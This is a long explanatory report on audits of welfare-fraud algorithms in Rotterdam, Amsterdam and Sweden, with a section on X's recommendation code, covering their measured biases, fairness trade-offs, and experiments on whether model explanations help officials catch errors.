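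The second test deals with this by scoring everyone twice, with gender set to male in one copy of the data and to female in the other. This gave every woman a male counterpart with the same age, address and history. Some inputs had to change together, because a person recorded as childless, for example, cannot also be recorded as having two children. The reporters found more than 130 such links by studying the code and the data.

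| Trait | Groups as they were | Same people with the trait changed |
|---|---|---|
| Age | The older the group, the lower its scores | Average score ranged from 0.45 to 0.559 |
| Dutch language requirement | People who had not passed were almost twice as likely to be above the line | More than 1.5 times as likely as if they had passed 720 days earlier |
| Gender | Women's average score was 0.01 higher | Almost 0.02 higher |
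| Parenthood | Parents were above the line almost 1.7 times as often as their numbers would suggest | 1.09 times as often with one child |

The two columns differ for parents because having a child added little to the score by itself. Most of the gap between parents and people without children came from facts that often accompany having a child, such as a past relationship. Being a woman raised the score, but other facts about the women in the data partly offset this. Overall, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the line.

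Language had a larger effect. About 20 inputs concerned it, and when the reporters changed all the measures of Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. The model did not use ethnicity or place of birth, but the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination by origin. The city later agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for a migrant background, but noted that some people born in the Netherlands also struggle to read and write. For the input recording which language someone spoke, half the people had the code 0, and the city did not know what that code meant.

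Traits that raised a person's risk score also had a cumulative effect. When the reporters gave everyone in the data the traits of a migrant mother, more than 26 percent scored above the line, over five times as many as when they gave everyone the traits of a single Dutch man. WIRED showed the effect on a ranking of 30,000 people, in which those above position 27,000 risked investigation. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam was at position 16,815. Changing the sex to female moved the profile up 4,542 places. Adding two children, the end of a long relationship and trouble paying bills moved it up another 7,360, past position 27,000.

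Those positions are approximate because the city did not release its real ranking. Lighthouse Reports simulated one from the average and spread of the scores. Changing traits one at a time can also produce unlikely profiles, such as a pensioner with a toddler. The reporters repeated their tests on the artificial records and mostly got similar results.

The training data also gave them a reason to distrust the effect of age. People under 27 made up almost 7 percent of welfare recipients in the city, so a representative sample would have contained about 880 of them, but the training data contained only 52. Age was the most influential input, yet the model learned its effect for the youngest recipients from very few examples. This does not explain why 40-year-olds scored higher than 60-year-olds.

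### Whether the model found irregularities

According to the city's evaluations, the model performed 50 percent better than random selection. If this refers to the share of investigations that found an irregularity, the gain was modest. About 21 percent of randomly selected recipients had an irregularity, so about 32 of every 100 people the model flagged would have one, and the other 68 would be investigated unnecessarily. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the evaluation for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing".

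A trial of the first version suggests that this is too harsh, at least for 2017. The municipality of Rotterdam had investigators examine 151 people from the thousand highest scores and 101 from all recipients. The investigators did not know who was in which group. They ended a benefit or reclaimed money in 40.4 percent of the high-scoring cases and 30.7 percent of the others, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups this small (p = 0.13). They ended benefits in 22.5 percent of the high-scoring cases and 8.9 percent of the others, which is a clearer difference (p < 0.01).

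The project team itself had doubts about what the model had learned. Everyone in the high-scoring group already appeared in the city's fraud records, compared with 31 percent of the random group. The team warned of a self-reinforcing loop, in which the model keeps selecting people who were previously under suspicion and misses new suspects. High scorers were also more likely to have left welfare for a job or a course before the investigation began (8 percent against 3). The team suspected that frequent contact with the city came before both good and bad outcomes, and that the model had learned only its link to the bad ones.

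An early prototype made a more obvious mistake. It learned that people with an address in Suriname or the Dutch city of Breda were often not entitled to benefits from Rotterdam. That was true, but investigators had probably entered those addresses after finding out where the people lived. The team then wrote a program to reconstruct what the city had known just before each investigation. An auditor could have found the rule by reading the model, but could have explained it only by knowing how staff filled in the records.

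### What the auditors could not find out

The city withheld the labels showing whether each person in the training data had an irregularity. Without them, the reporters could not calculate false positive rates for men and women, as ProPublica had done for black and white defendants. Young mothers may have scored high because the model was wrong about them, or because they more often failed to report a change in their household. Changing only a person's gender in the input shows that gender affected the score, but not whether the higher score was accurate.

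Opinions differ on how much this matters. Tamilla Abdul-Aliyeva, a researcher at Amnesty International, holds that using such an input to select people is enough to establish discrimination, even if it does not raise their scores. On that view, an auditor needs only the list of inputs. A city that defends its model as an efficient way to find errors needs to know the outcomes, because the defence fails if the model is no better at finding errors among the groups it flags most. Even with the outcomes, different measures of fairness could conflict, as they did for COMPAS.

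The labels would also have reflected how people were selected for checks. Some people in the training data were selected at random, others because of anonymous tips or because the city was checking a particular group, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Suppose tips uncover more irregularities than random checks do, and most of the women were selected because of tips. The model would then associate women with irregularities even if irregularities were no more common among women. The city would not say how it had selected each person.

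This selection also made the people in the training data unlike those the model later scored. About half the people in the data had an irregularity, compared with 21 percent in a random sample, so their scores tended to be higher than those of recipients in general. The comparisons between groups probably still hold, but the exact share of each group above the line may not.

The results do not necessarily apply to every year. The reporters tested the version used in 2020 and 2021, which shared 70 percent of its inputs with the 2017–2018 version. In the city's 2017 trial, women made up 44 percent of the high-scoring group and 58 percent of the random group, so the first version may have flagged women less often than men. Someone the city investigated in 2018 cannot rely on an audit of the 2020 model to explain why.

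Recipients could request their own score and inputs under EU data protection law, and some did so at the reporters' suggestion. Their requests helped establish whether the model had selected them, which the city's invitation did not make clear.

### Why Rotterdam stopped using the model

The Rotterdam Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), an independent office that examines the city's administration, had identified the problem before the reporters obtained the model. Its April 2021 report, *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), found that nobody could trace how the city had made ethical choices about the welfare model, and that recipients could not properly see what part the model had played in their invitation. The office also warned that low literacy could be a proxy for other characteristics and bias the results, and that the city had done too little to prevent this.

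Some of its criticism concerned the organisation as a whole. The city had no complete list of its algorithms, no one with overall responsibility for them and no routine for checking whether they worked better than older methods. The trade union federation FNV (2021) pointed out that the auditors had also found no documentation showing how the welfare model worked. Without such documentation, the city could hardly account for the model to anyone else.

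The city's executive accepted all six of the Court of Audit's recommendations, and the Court's auditors explained their report to a council committee that September. In February, the city's internal auditors had also asked for more transparency and better protection against bias. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), the last investigations based on the model ended during 2021, and the city then selected people at random. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had changed the inputs four times and suspended the model because it could not remove the bias its own tests had found.

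The reporters received the model file more than a year later, so their audit did not end the model's use. The audit measured a bias that the Court of Audit had described as a possibility. It also contradicted Richard Moti, the alderman who had said in 2021 that there was "no bias in both the input and output". Todd Feathers noted in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the public got a full picture six years after the model went into use.

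At the council's request, the city began preparing a successor model in late 2021. It planned to train the model only on data about people it had selected at random, which would exclude cases that came from tips and targeted checks. It also wanted a "glass box" whose scores staff could explain to each recipient. Amsterdam later tried this approach with what Lighthouse Reports describes as an explainable boosting machine. Rotterdam had paused its own work by September 2023.

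### X: published code without the trained model

In March 2023 Twitter (later renamed X) published much of the code that selected posts for users' feeds. Its announcement, *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), explained that a neural network with about 48 million weights estimated how likely a user was to react to each post in various ways. The system multiplied each probability by a fixed number and added up the results to score the post. The company also published those numbers, including 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report. At equal probability, a reply therefore added 27 times as much to a post's score as a like.

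But the company withheld the network's weights and the training data, so nobody outside could calculate the probabilities. It also left out the code for advertising and some of the code that protects users from abuse. The published numbers were a snapshot, since the company adjusted them from time to time and could change the live settings without changing the code. Readers of the code found labels marking posts from Elon Musk, Democrats and Republicans. Engineers said these served only to collect statistics, and the company removed them. Outsiders could not test that explanation on the running system.

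In January 2026 X published code for a newer system, based on the same type of network as xAI's language model Grok. The release listed the reactions the system predicts but omitted the numbers it multiplies them by, so outsiders could see less of the scoring than in 2023. Like the 2023 release, it also lacked the production model's weights and the training data. The reporters investigating Rotterdam's system were in a similar position before they obtained the model file, because they could study the design but not calculate any scores.

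### Sweden: results without the model

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used a machine learning model to decide which parents to investigate when they claimed benefits for staying at home with a sick child. Unlike Rotterdam, it refused to give Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* the code, the model or the list of inputs. The reporters instead obtained aggregate figures on people investigated in 2017, some selected by the model and some at random. The figures gave totals by gender, foreign background, income and education, and the results of the investigations.

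They could therefore make the comparison that Rotterdam had prevented. In 2024 they reported that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree, including many who had done nothing wrong. But they could not change one trait and run the model again, so they could not tell which inputs caused the differences. Separate totals for gender and income also don't show how the model treated women on low incomes in particular. The agency argued that disclosing more would help people evade its checks. Rotterdam had argued the same before it handed over its model.

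## Amsterdam: a model built to be explainable

Amsterdam built a model whose scores staff could explain, which Rotterdam had hoped for. The city began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) in 2019 to screen new welfare applications. It tested the model for bias before it could affect anyone's application, and when journalists asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city sent them immediately. The city then tried Smart Check on real applicants, found that it wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, and abandoned it.

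In Amsterdam a caseworker reads every application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to take over this first screening, send fewer people to the investigators, and be right about a larger share of them. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

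### One curve per feature

Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first software for building this type of model. Like Rotterdam's model, it adds up many small decision trees, but here each tree uses only one feature. The program adds a small tree for assets, then one for addresses, and so on through the features, and repeats this cycle many times. Each step is so small that the order of the features hardly matters. All the trees for assets add up to one curve, which shows how many points each level of assets adds or subtracts.

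*Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis* (2023), which applies the method to multiple sclerosis, gives the general formula. With 15 features it is

g(p) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅).

Here p is the predicted probability, β₀ is a starting value, x₁ is the applicant's value for the first feature, and f₁ is that feature's curve. For a yes-or-no question, g is usually the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The program adds up the points on that scale and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Designers can also add terms for pairs of features, which makes the model more flexible but gives readers more terms to examine.

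Smart Check's 15 features included previous benefits, the applicant's total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to investigation.

Suppose the starting value is −0.4 and an applicant gets 0.5 for earlier benefits, −0.2 for assets, 0.6 for having several addresses and nothing for the other features. The sum is 0.5, which converts to a score of 0.62, so the application goes to investigation. Without the points for addresses, the sum would be −0.1 and the score 0.48, below the threshold.

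In a model without pair terms, everyone with that number of addresses gets the same 0.6 points, but in Rotterdam's model the effect of one fact depended on the others. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the explanations of single predictions as exact because they consist of the numbers that the model adds up. Rudin's objection that post-hoc explanations may misrepresent the model therefore does not apply.

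### Reviewers and welfare recipients

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who heads a university laboratory that the city consulted, warns that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to associate that group with more fraud. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

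In late 2021, city staff presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, which advised them in March 2022 to stop. The council consisted of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, and advised the city on welfare policy. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a site that documents the project from the city's side, the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, as the model did at that stage by using year of birth. It also thought the city was processing too much personal data to catch few offenders, since only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Its broadest complaint was that the city used algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

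The team removed age and some other variables and continued. In its account, the city calls citizen participation crucial to the model's development, and participation did change the list of features. But the council, which could only advise, had asked the city to end the experiment. The council needed only a list of the features and a description of the purpose to object, and its objections did not depend on the shape of any curve.

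Amsterdam's elected council members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker of the Green Party, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

### Four measures of the same mistakes

The city ran its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. A flag counts as wrong if the application did not merit investigation.

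| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged applicants, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who did not merit investigation (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

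The model flagged 34.58 percent of Dutch applicants and was wrong about 39.60 percent of those, so it wrongly flagged 13.7 percent of all Dutch applicants (0.3458 × 0.3960 = 0.137). It flagged 53.04 percent of non-Dutch applicants and was wrong about 33.33 percent of those, so it wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of all non-Dutch applicants (0.5304 × 0.3333 = 0.177).

According to the city's labels, 47 percent of Dutch applicants and 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants merited investigation. These base rates follow from the same table, because dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of applicants who did not merit investigation, which is 53 percent of the Dutch and 40 percent of the non-Dutch.

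Non-Dutch applicants fared worse than Dutch applicants on every measure except the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong. That rate was higher for Dutch applicants. Northpointe had defended COMPAS with the complement of this measure, the share of flags that were right.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share across groups. Officials reasoned that needless investigations harm the people investigated, so each group should bear the same burden. They rejected the false discovery rate because it concerned the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

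The table shows a weakness in the city's chosen measure. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 percent of non-Dutch applicants, the same share as for Dutch applicants, the measure would have been equal for the two groups. But all those mistakes would have fallen on the 40 percent of non-Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation. Of these, 34 percent would have faced an investigation, compared with 26 percent of the Dutch applicants who did not merit one.

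Whether that is acceptable is a political question. The city's audit office made the same point in 2023, when it criticised Amsterdam's executive for not itself making the hard decisions about whether to use particular algorithms (Bagchi, 2025, *AVG Onderzoek*, a study for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom). In a letter that October, after the pilot had ended, the executive agreed to decide questions of fairness itself and to approve high-risk algorithms (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*).

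### Reweighting the past cases

On the earlier applications, the first model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

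To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom merited investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. If each of the 40 Western cases counts 1.25 times and each of the 60 non-Western cases counts 0.83 times, both groups have a weighted total of 50. For cases that did not merit investigation, the Western ones count less and the non-Western ones count more. The program then fits its trees to weighted data in which nationality and the outcome are unrelated. The numbers here are invented, but Amsterdam's weights went in these directions.

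After reweighting, the model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. Men were as likely as before to be wrongly flagged. The gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did a gap that disadvantaged full-time parents, which the city had not looked for.

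Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned officials that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall and still leave, for example, women with a migration background worse off. The results for parents support his general point that a correction for one trait can harm a group defined by another, but they do not cover the combinations of traits that concerned him most.

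Chouldechova's identity for COMPAS showed that an imperfect model cannot equalise all the error measures at once when base rates differ, but such a model can still reduce several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the theorem when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed, so that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition".

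The figures for the first model provide a counterexample. If better information had let the city avoid half of the wrong flags in each group without losing any correct ones, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants would have changed as follows.

| Measure | Gap in the first model | Gap with half the wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 16.5 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 4.7 points |
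| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.0 points |

All four gaps shrink but remain. The trade-off Amsterdam met when it reweighted its data resulted from the particular correction it used. This matters because a council that believes every improvement must do equal harm elsewhere has no reason to ask for a better model.

### The pilot

For a few months between April and August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

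The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. The city had wanted to investigate fewer applications and find more that merited investigation. Lighthouse Reports also found that the number of investigations mostly rose, and that the applications the model flagged merited investigation at about the same rate as those caseworkers had flagged.

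The city's own account is milder than the journalists'. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' version is better supported because they published the underlying counts, and the city's summary gives no figures. The comparison with caseworkers is weak in both versions. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city had no parallel result to compare, but according to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed the same applications.

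It may still be fair to call the evidence of bias "inconclusive." If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of all applicants, a 22 percent difference would mean it wrongly flagged about 132 women and 108 men. If the model treated both sexes alike, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He wanted about another year of testing.

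### What the curves could not show

A curve shows how many points the model gives an applicant for having, for example, four addresses, but not how many addresses migrants have compared with other applicants, or how often applicants with four addresses had made no mistake. Nationality was not a feature, so it had no curve. The city could find differences between groups only by running the model on many applications and counting its errors for each group.

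The curves also reproduce whatever the labels contain. Amsterdam's label recorded whether staff thought an application worth investigating, and the city admitted this judgement was subjective. A flag therefore counts as correct if staff agreed with it, though the applicant may have done nothing wrong. If staff were harder on some groups, that also might not show up in the error counts.

Another problem lay in the mix of cases. Staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, but in ordinary practice caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent. Suppose exactly half of the training cases merited investigation and 7 percent of new applications do, and that the two sets are otherwise alike. In the training data a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27 to 1. Among new applications the odds for the same person are

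1.27 × 7/93 = 0.096 to 1,

which is a chance of about 9 percent. Under these assumptions most people just above the threshold would face a needless investigation. The curves would look the same in both settings, since a change in the mix alone shifts only the starting value. The true share may be higher than 7 percent because caseworkers miss some cases, but the direction of the problem is clear.

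Lighthouse Reports therefore suspects that the threshold was too low. That would explain the extra investigations, but not why the bias changed direction. A higher threshold might have prevented the extra investigations, though nobody tried one in the pilot. The reweighting may have gone too far, but the same model had looked nearly unbiased on earlier data, so something else probably differed. The applicants may have changed, staff may have judged them differently, or some of the shift may have been chance. The pilot's bias also resembled that of the caseworkers, whose past decisions had shaped the training data. Nobody has established which of these explanations is right.

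### An audit that the city ran for the journalists

The journalists had the code, the documentation and several versions of the model, so they could score an invented applicant. To count the model's mistakes, they also needed the records of real applicants, which EU data protection law prevented the city from sharing. They therefore wrote the tests and sent them to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it believes this arrangement is the first of its kind.

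The totals showed correct and mistaken flags before and after reweighting for eight groupings, including gender, citizenship, parenthood and several age limits. The Rotterdam audit lacked such data because the city had withheld the outcomes. But as in Sweden, each total covered only one trait, so the journalists could not examine women without Dutch citizenship as a separate group.

This kind of audit depends on the operator's honesty. The city could have sent invented numbers, and the journalists could check them only against the city's internal reports, which largely matched them. The results embarrassed the city, which makes deliberate manipulation less likely.

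Poor record-keeping was the more concrete problem. When officials repeated parts of their own analysis, they could not recreate the original split between training and test data. The new results for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions stayed the same, but neither side could say exactly why the numbers had changed.

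The city could easily have prevented part of this by saving a record of how the data were divided and publishing a cryptographic commitment to its files, as Kroll and colleagues proposed for programs. The journalists could then have confirmed that officials were using the same files. A commitment would not show that the records were accurate or that officials had run the tests as written. Someone with a legal right to see the records, such as the city's audit office, would have to check that by repeating some of the tests.

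### The entry in the Algorithm Register

Residents are more likely to look up Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register, a public website where Dutch government bodies describe the algorithms they use. Registration is voluntary. In September 2025, Bagchi counted 1,074 entries, of which 66 were from Amsterdam, far more than any other city in the ten largest. Breda had none, although it had searched for fraud in poor neighbourhoods with a data-matching method that had no legal basis.

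The city submitted Smart Check in spring 2023, before the pilot results existed. *Researchworthiness*, the machine-translated English version of the Algorithm Register entry, now gives its status as "Out of use" and its end date as September 2023. The city last changed the entry on 10 September 2025, but the text still describes the pilot as under way and lists the advantages officials expected from it.

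| Advantage in the register entry | Result of the pilot, according to Lighthouse Reports |
|---|---|
| The model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics | It wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often |
| It selects applications better than a member of staff | The share of flags that were right barely changed |
| Unnecessary investigations become less common | Investigations mostly increased |

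The entry gives no results from the pilot and no reason for ending it. A resident reading it would learn that the city had stopped using a fairer and more accurate system. The Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* shows that the city changed dozens of other entries on the same day, so the edit was probably part of a general update. In October 2023 the executive had promised to improve the register's quality.

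Nobody is required to correct such an entry. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), the state secretary told parliament that a legal duty to register was not yet appropriate. He had asked the central government's audit service to check whether the entries were complete and of good quality. A useful check would compare each entry with the evaluation of the system it describes.

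### Whether explainability failed

In late November 2023 the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later explained that he could not have justified an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him for it. The council agreed to his decision the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

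Critics such as de Zwart think the outcome discredits the approach. The city chose a readable model, consulted experts, tested for bias and corrected what it found, and the model still treated people unequally. De Zwart thinks the purpose itself was the mistake, because he doubts that a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what citizens will do. Improving the model's curves or running a successful pilot would not answer that objection.

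Others see a city that tested an idea, measured the harm and stopped before it spread. The evidence supports this reading of the decision to stop. Rotterdam's model and Robodebt each ran for years, whereas Amsterdam ended its pilot within months, and an alderman had to defend the decision before elected politicians who could question him. The city could make that decision because it had counted mistakes by group, a task that a readable design cannot perform and that the city could have done just as well with a black-box model.

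The openness was less help to the people the model scored. About 20 months earlier, their representatives on the Participation Council had advised the city to stop, and some applicants in the pilot then went through investigations they would otherwise have avoided. The city closed the council in 2024.

Ending Smart Check also returned the screening to caseworkers, whom the city's own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the city planned to add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to learn whether bias influences whom staff investigate. It had also promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed that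 report several times.

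## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

Amsterdam's staff could explain any score Smart Check produced, but an explanation protects an applicant only if it leads someone to notice that the score is wrong. Many laws on automated decisions assume this will happen. To limit risks to fundamental rights, for example, the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems from December 2027. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving people a model's advice, with or without an explanation of how the model works, and checking whether they correct its mistakes.

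### Apartment prices and a visible formula

An early series of four experiments used apartments in New York. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people, recruited online, to estimate selling prices with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment. Some people saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw its formula. The simpler of two versions was

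price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

A one-bathroom, 750-square-foot apartment therefore comes to $840,000. The other version used eight facts, but the researchers chose apartments for which the two versions almost always gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in people's answers came from how the model looked to them.

People who saw the simple formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But they followed its advice on ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model. Both groups would have done better by copying the model exactly.

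The formula ignores bedrooms, so it can overprice an apartment that has more bathrooms than bedrooms. It valued one real apartment in the test, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, at $1.19 million, though it had sold for $649,000. The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula put its price at about $1.5 million. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who could not. Estimated from the published statistics, the difference was small in the first experiment, about 0.2 standard deviations, and larger in the second, about 0.35. The second experiment repeated the test with lower prices.

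The researchers considered two possible reasons. People who understood the formula had just guessed, correctly, that the model would predict a high price, and that price may have stuck in their minds. Or the formula may have given them so much to look at that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms.

In the third experiment, people wrote down their own price for every apartment before they saw the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. The fourth dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction. Those who saw the formula still did worse, again by about 0.35 standard deviations, so the first explanation cannot fully account for the result. Some participants also saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message led people to correct the model more, and among those who saw it, the formula no longer made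 a significant difference. This fits the second explanation, that people had too much information.

Such a warning requires somebody to know in advance which cases will mislead the model. The researchers knew because they had read the formula and seen that it added $350,000 for every bathroom. An open model helped people who had time to look for its weaknesses, but hindered those judging one apartment after another. If the same holds in government, publishing a model will help an auditor more than a caseworker with a full list of appointments. However, the participants were lay people earning at most $2.50, and officials might behave differently.

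### What oversight policies take for granted

Few lawmakers have asked for this kind of evidence. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by having an official approve each result. Another 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement, which generally means the official can overrule the model, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information.

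Green found that most research contradicts the hope that people will catch a model's errors. People often overrule good advice and accept bad advice, and explanations can increase their trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong. Part of the difficulty is that agencies buy models because they expect them to predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to check the predictions. One exception is an evaluation of Allegheny County's child protection tool, which found that call screeners overrode many of the tool's errors.

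A study's main result can hide what matters for oversight. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80. The invented figures below show what might happen if officials also received a persuasive explanation.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 56 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong advice overruled | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct final decisions | 66 of 100 | 72 of 100 |

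The explanation improves decisions overall, because the model is usually right and officials now follow it more often. But they catch only four of its mistakes instead of ten. An agency could truthfully report that explanations had made its staff more accurate, even though officials were now less likely to catch the mistake when the model misjudged someone.

Oversight rules also affect who takes the blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green argues that the people who decided to use such a system bear more responsibility than the officer operating it, and that requiring a human check makes it easier for those decision-makers to avoid responsibility.

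Green sees the Loomis judgment as an example of the confusion. The Wisconsin court valued risk scores for improving sentencing, yet upheld the sentence because the score had not changed it. Scores cannot improve sentencing if they may not change any decisions. Green proposes reviewing systems before they are used instead of relying on individual officials. An agency would have to justify a new system in writing, include evidence that the planned human checks work, and obtain approval after a public review. A forum could then judge the agency's case before anyone is harmed, though it would still need the expertise to do so.

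### Tests with professionals

A field experiment in a European public employment service suggests that experts' knowledge of their field can hinder them, though it might be expected to help them do better than the apartment guessers. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, gave job counsellors a model that rated newly unemployed people's risk of being out of work for a year or more. In three job centres, 77 counsellors saw only the rating and score. In three others, 79 also saw the six facts that mattered most according to SHAP, the method that divides credit for a score among its inputs. The counsellors could change any rating, and the researchers later checked who had found work.

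The counsellors tended to think that a university degree protects people from long unemployment, whereas the model associated a degree with higher risk. The researchers analysed 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high risk. When the explanation did not mention a degree, counsellors who saw explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those who did not. When it did, their accuracy fell by a further 10.4 points, mostly because of cases in which they overruled the model. The researchers think that the explanation drew the counsellors' attention to the degree, whose effect they disputed, and away from everything else in the file.

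The experiment covered only six job centres, and differences between their towns may have affected the results. This is especially a concern for the 3.5-point figure. The 10.4-point figure is more secure, because a general difference between the centres would affect cases with and without the degree alike. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), reported that counsellors became more confident in their final assessment when an explanation named causes they already believed in.

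*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would stop a model from discriminating. It recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

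One group decided alone. A second group received advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality. A third received advice from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed the reasons for each recommendation, so a participant might see two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female".

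The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. They favoured women when they had no advice, but men when the discriminatory model advised them. They often disagreed with the model, choosing an applicant only about 55 percent of the time even when it graded that applicant two steps higher, but they did not specifically correct for its discrimination. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

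The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the explanations, because both groups with a model received them. But showing participants the discrimination on screen was not enough to make them reject it. They also had a financial reason to accept it. In the banking task, the discriminatory model was right about 92 percent of the time and the fair one about 85 percent, measured on the applicants the researchers had used to build them. The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule a model.

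Prejudice can influence which advice people accept from an algorithm. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments, each with between 605 and 1,345 participants. People overruled the algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but they were more willing to follow its advice when it matched ethnic stereotypes. An official with this bias would be more likely to miss errors that fit a stereotype, and so would fail to protect the people who most need the check.

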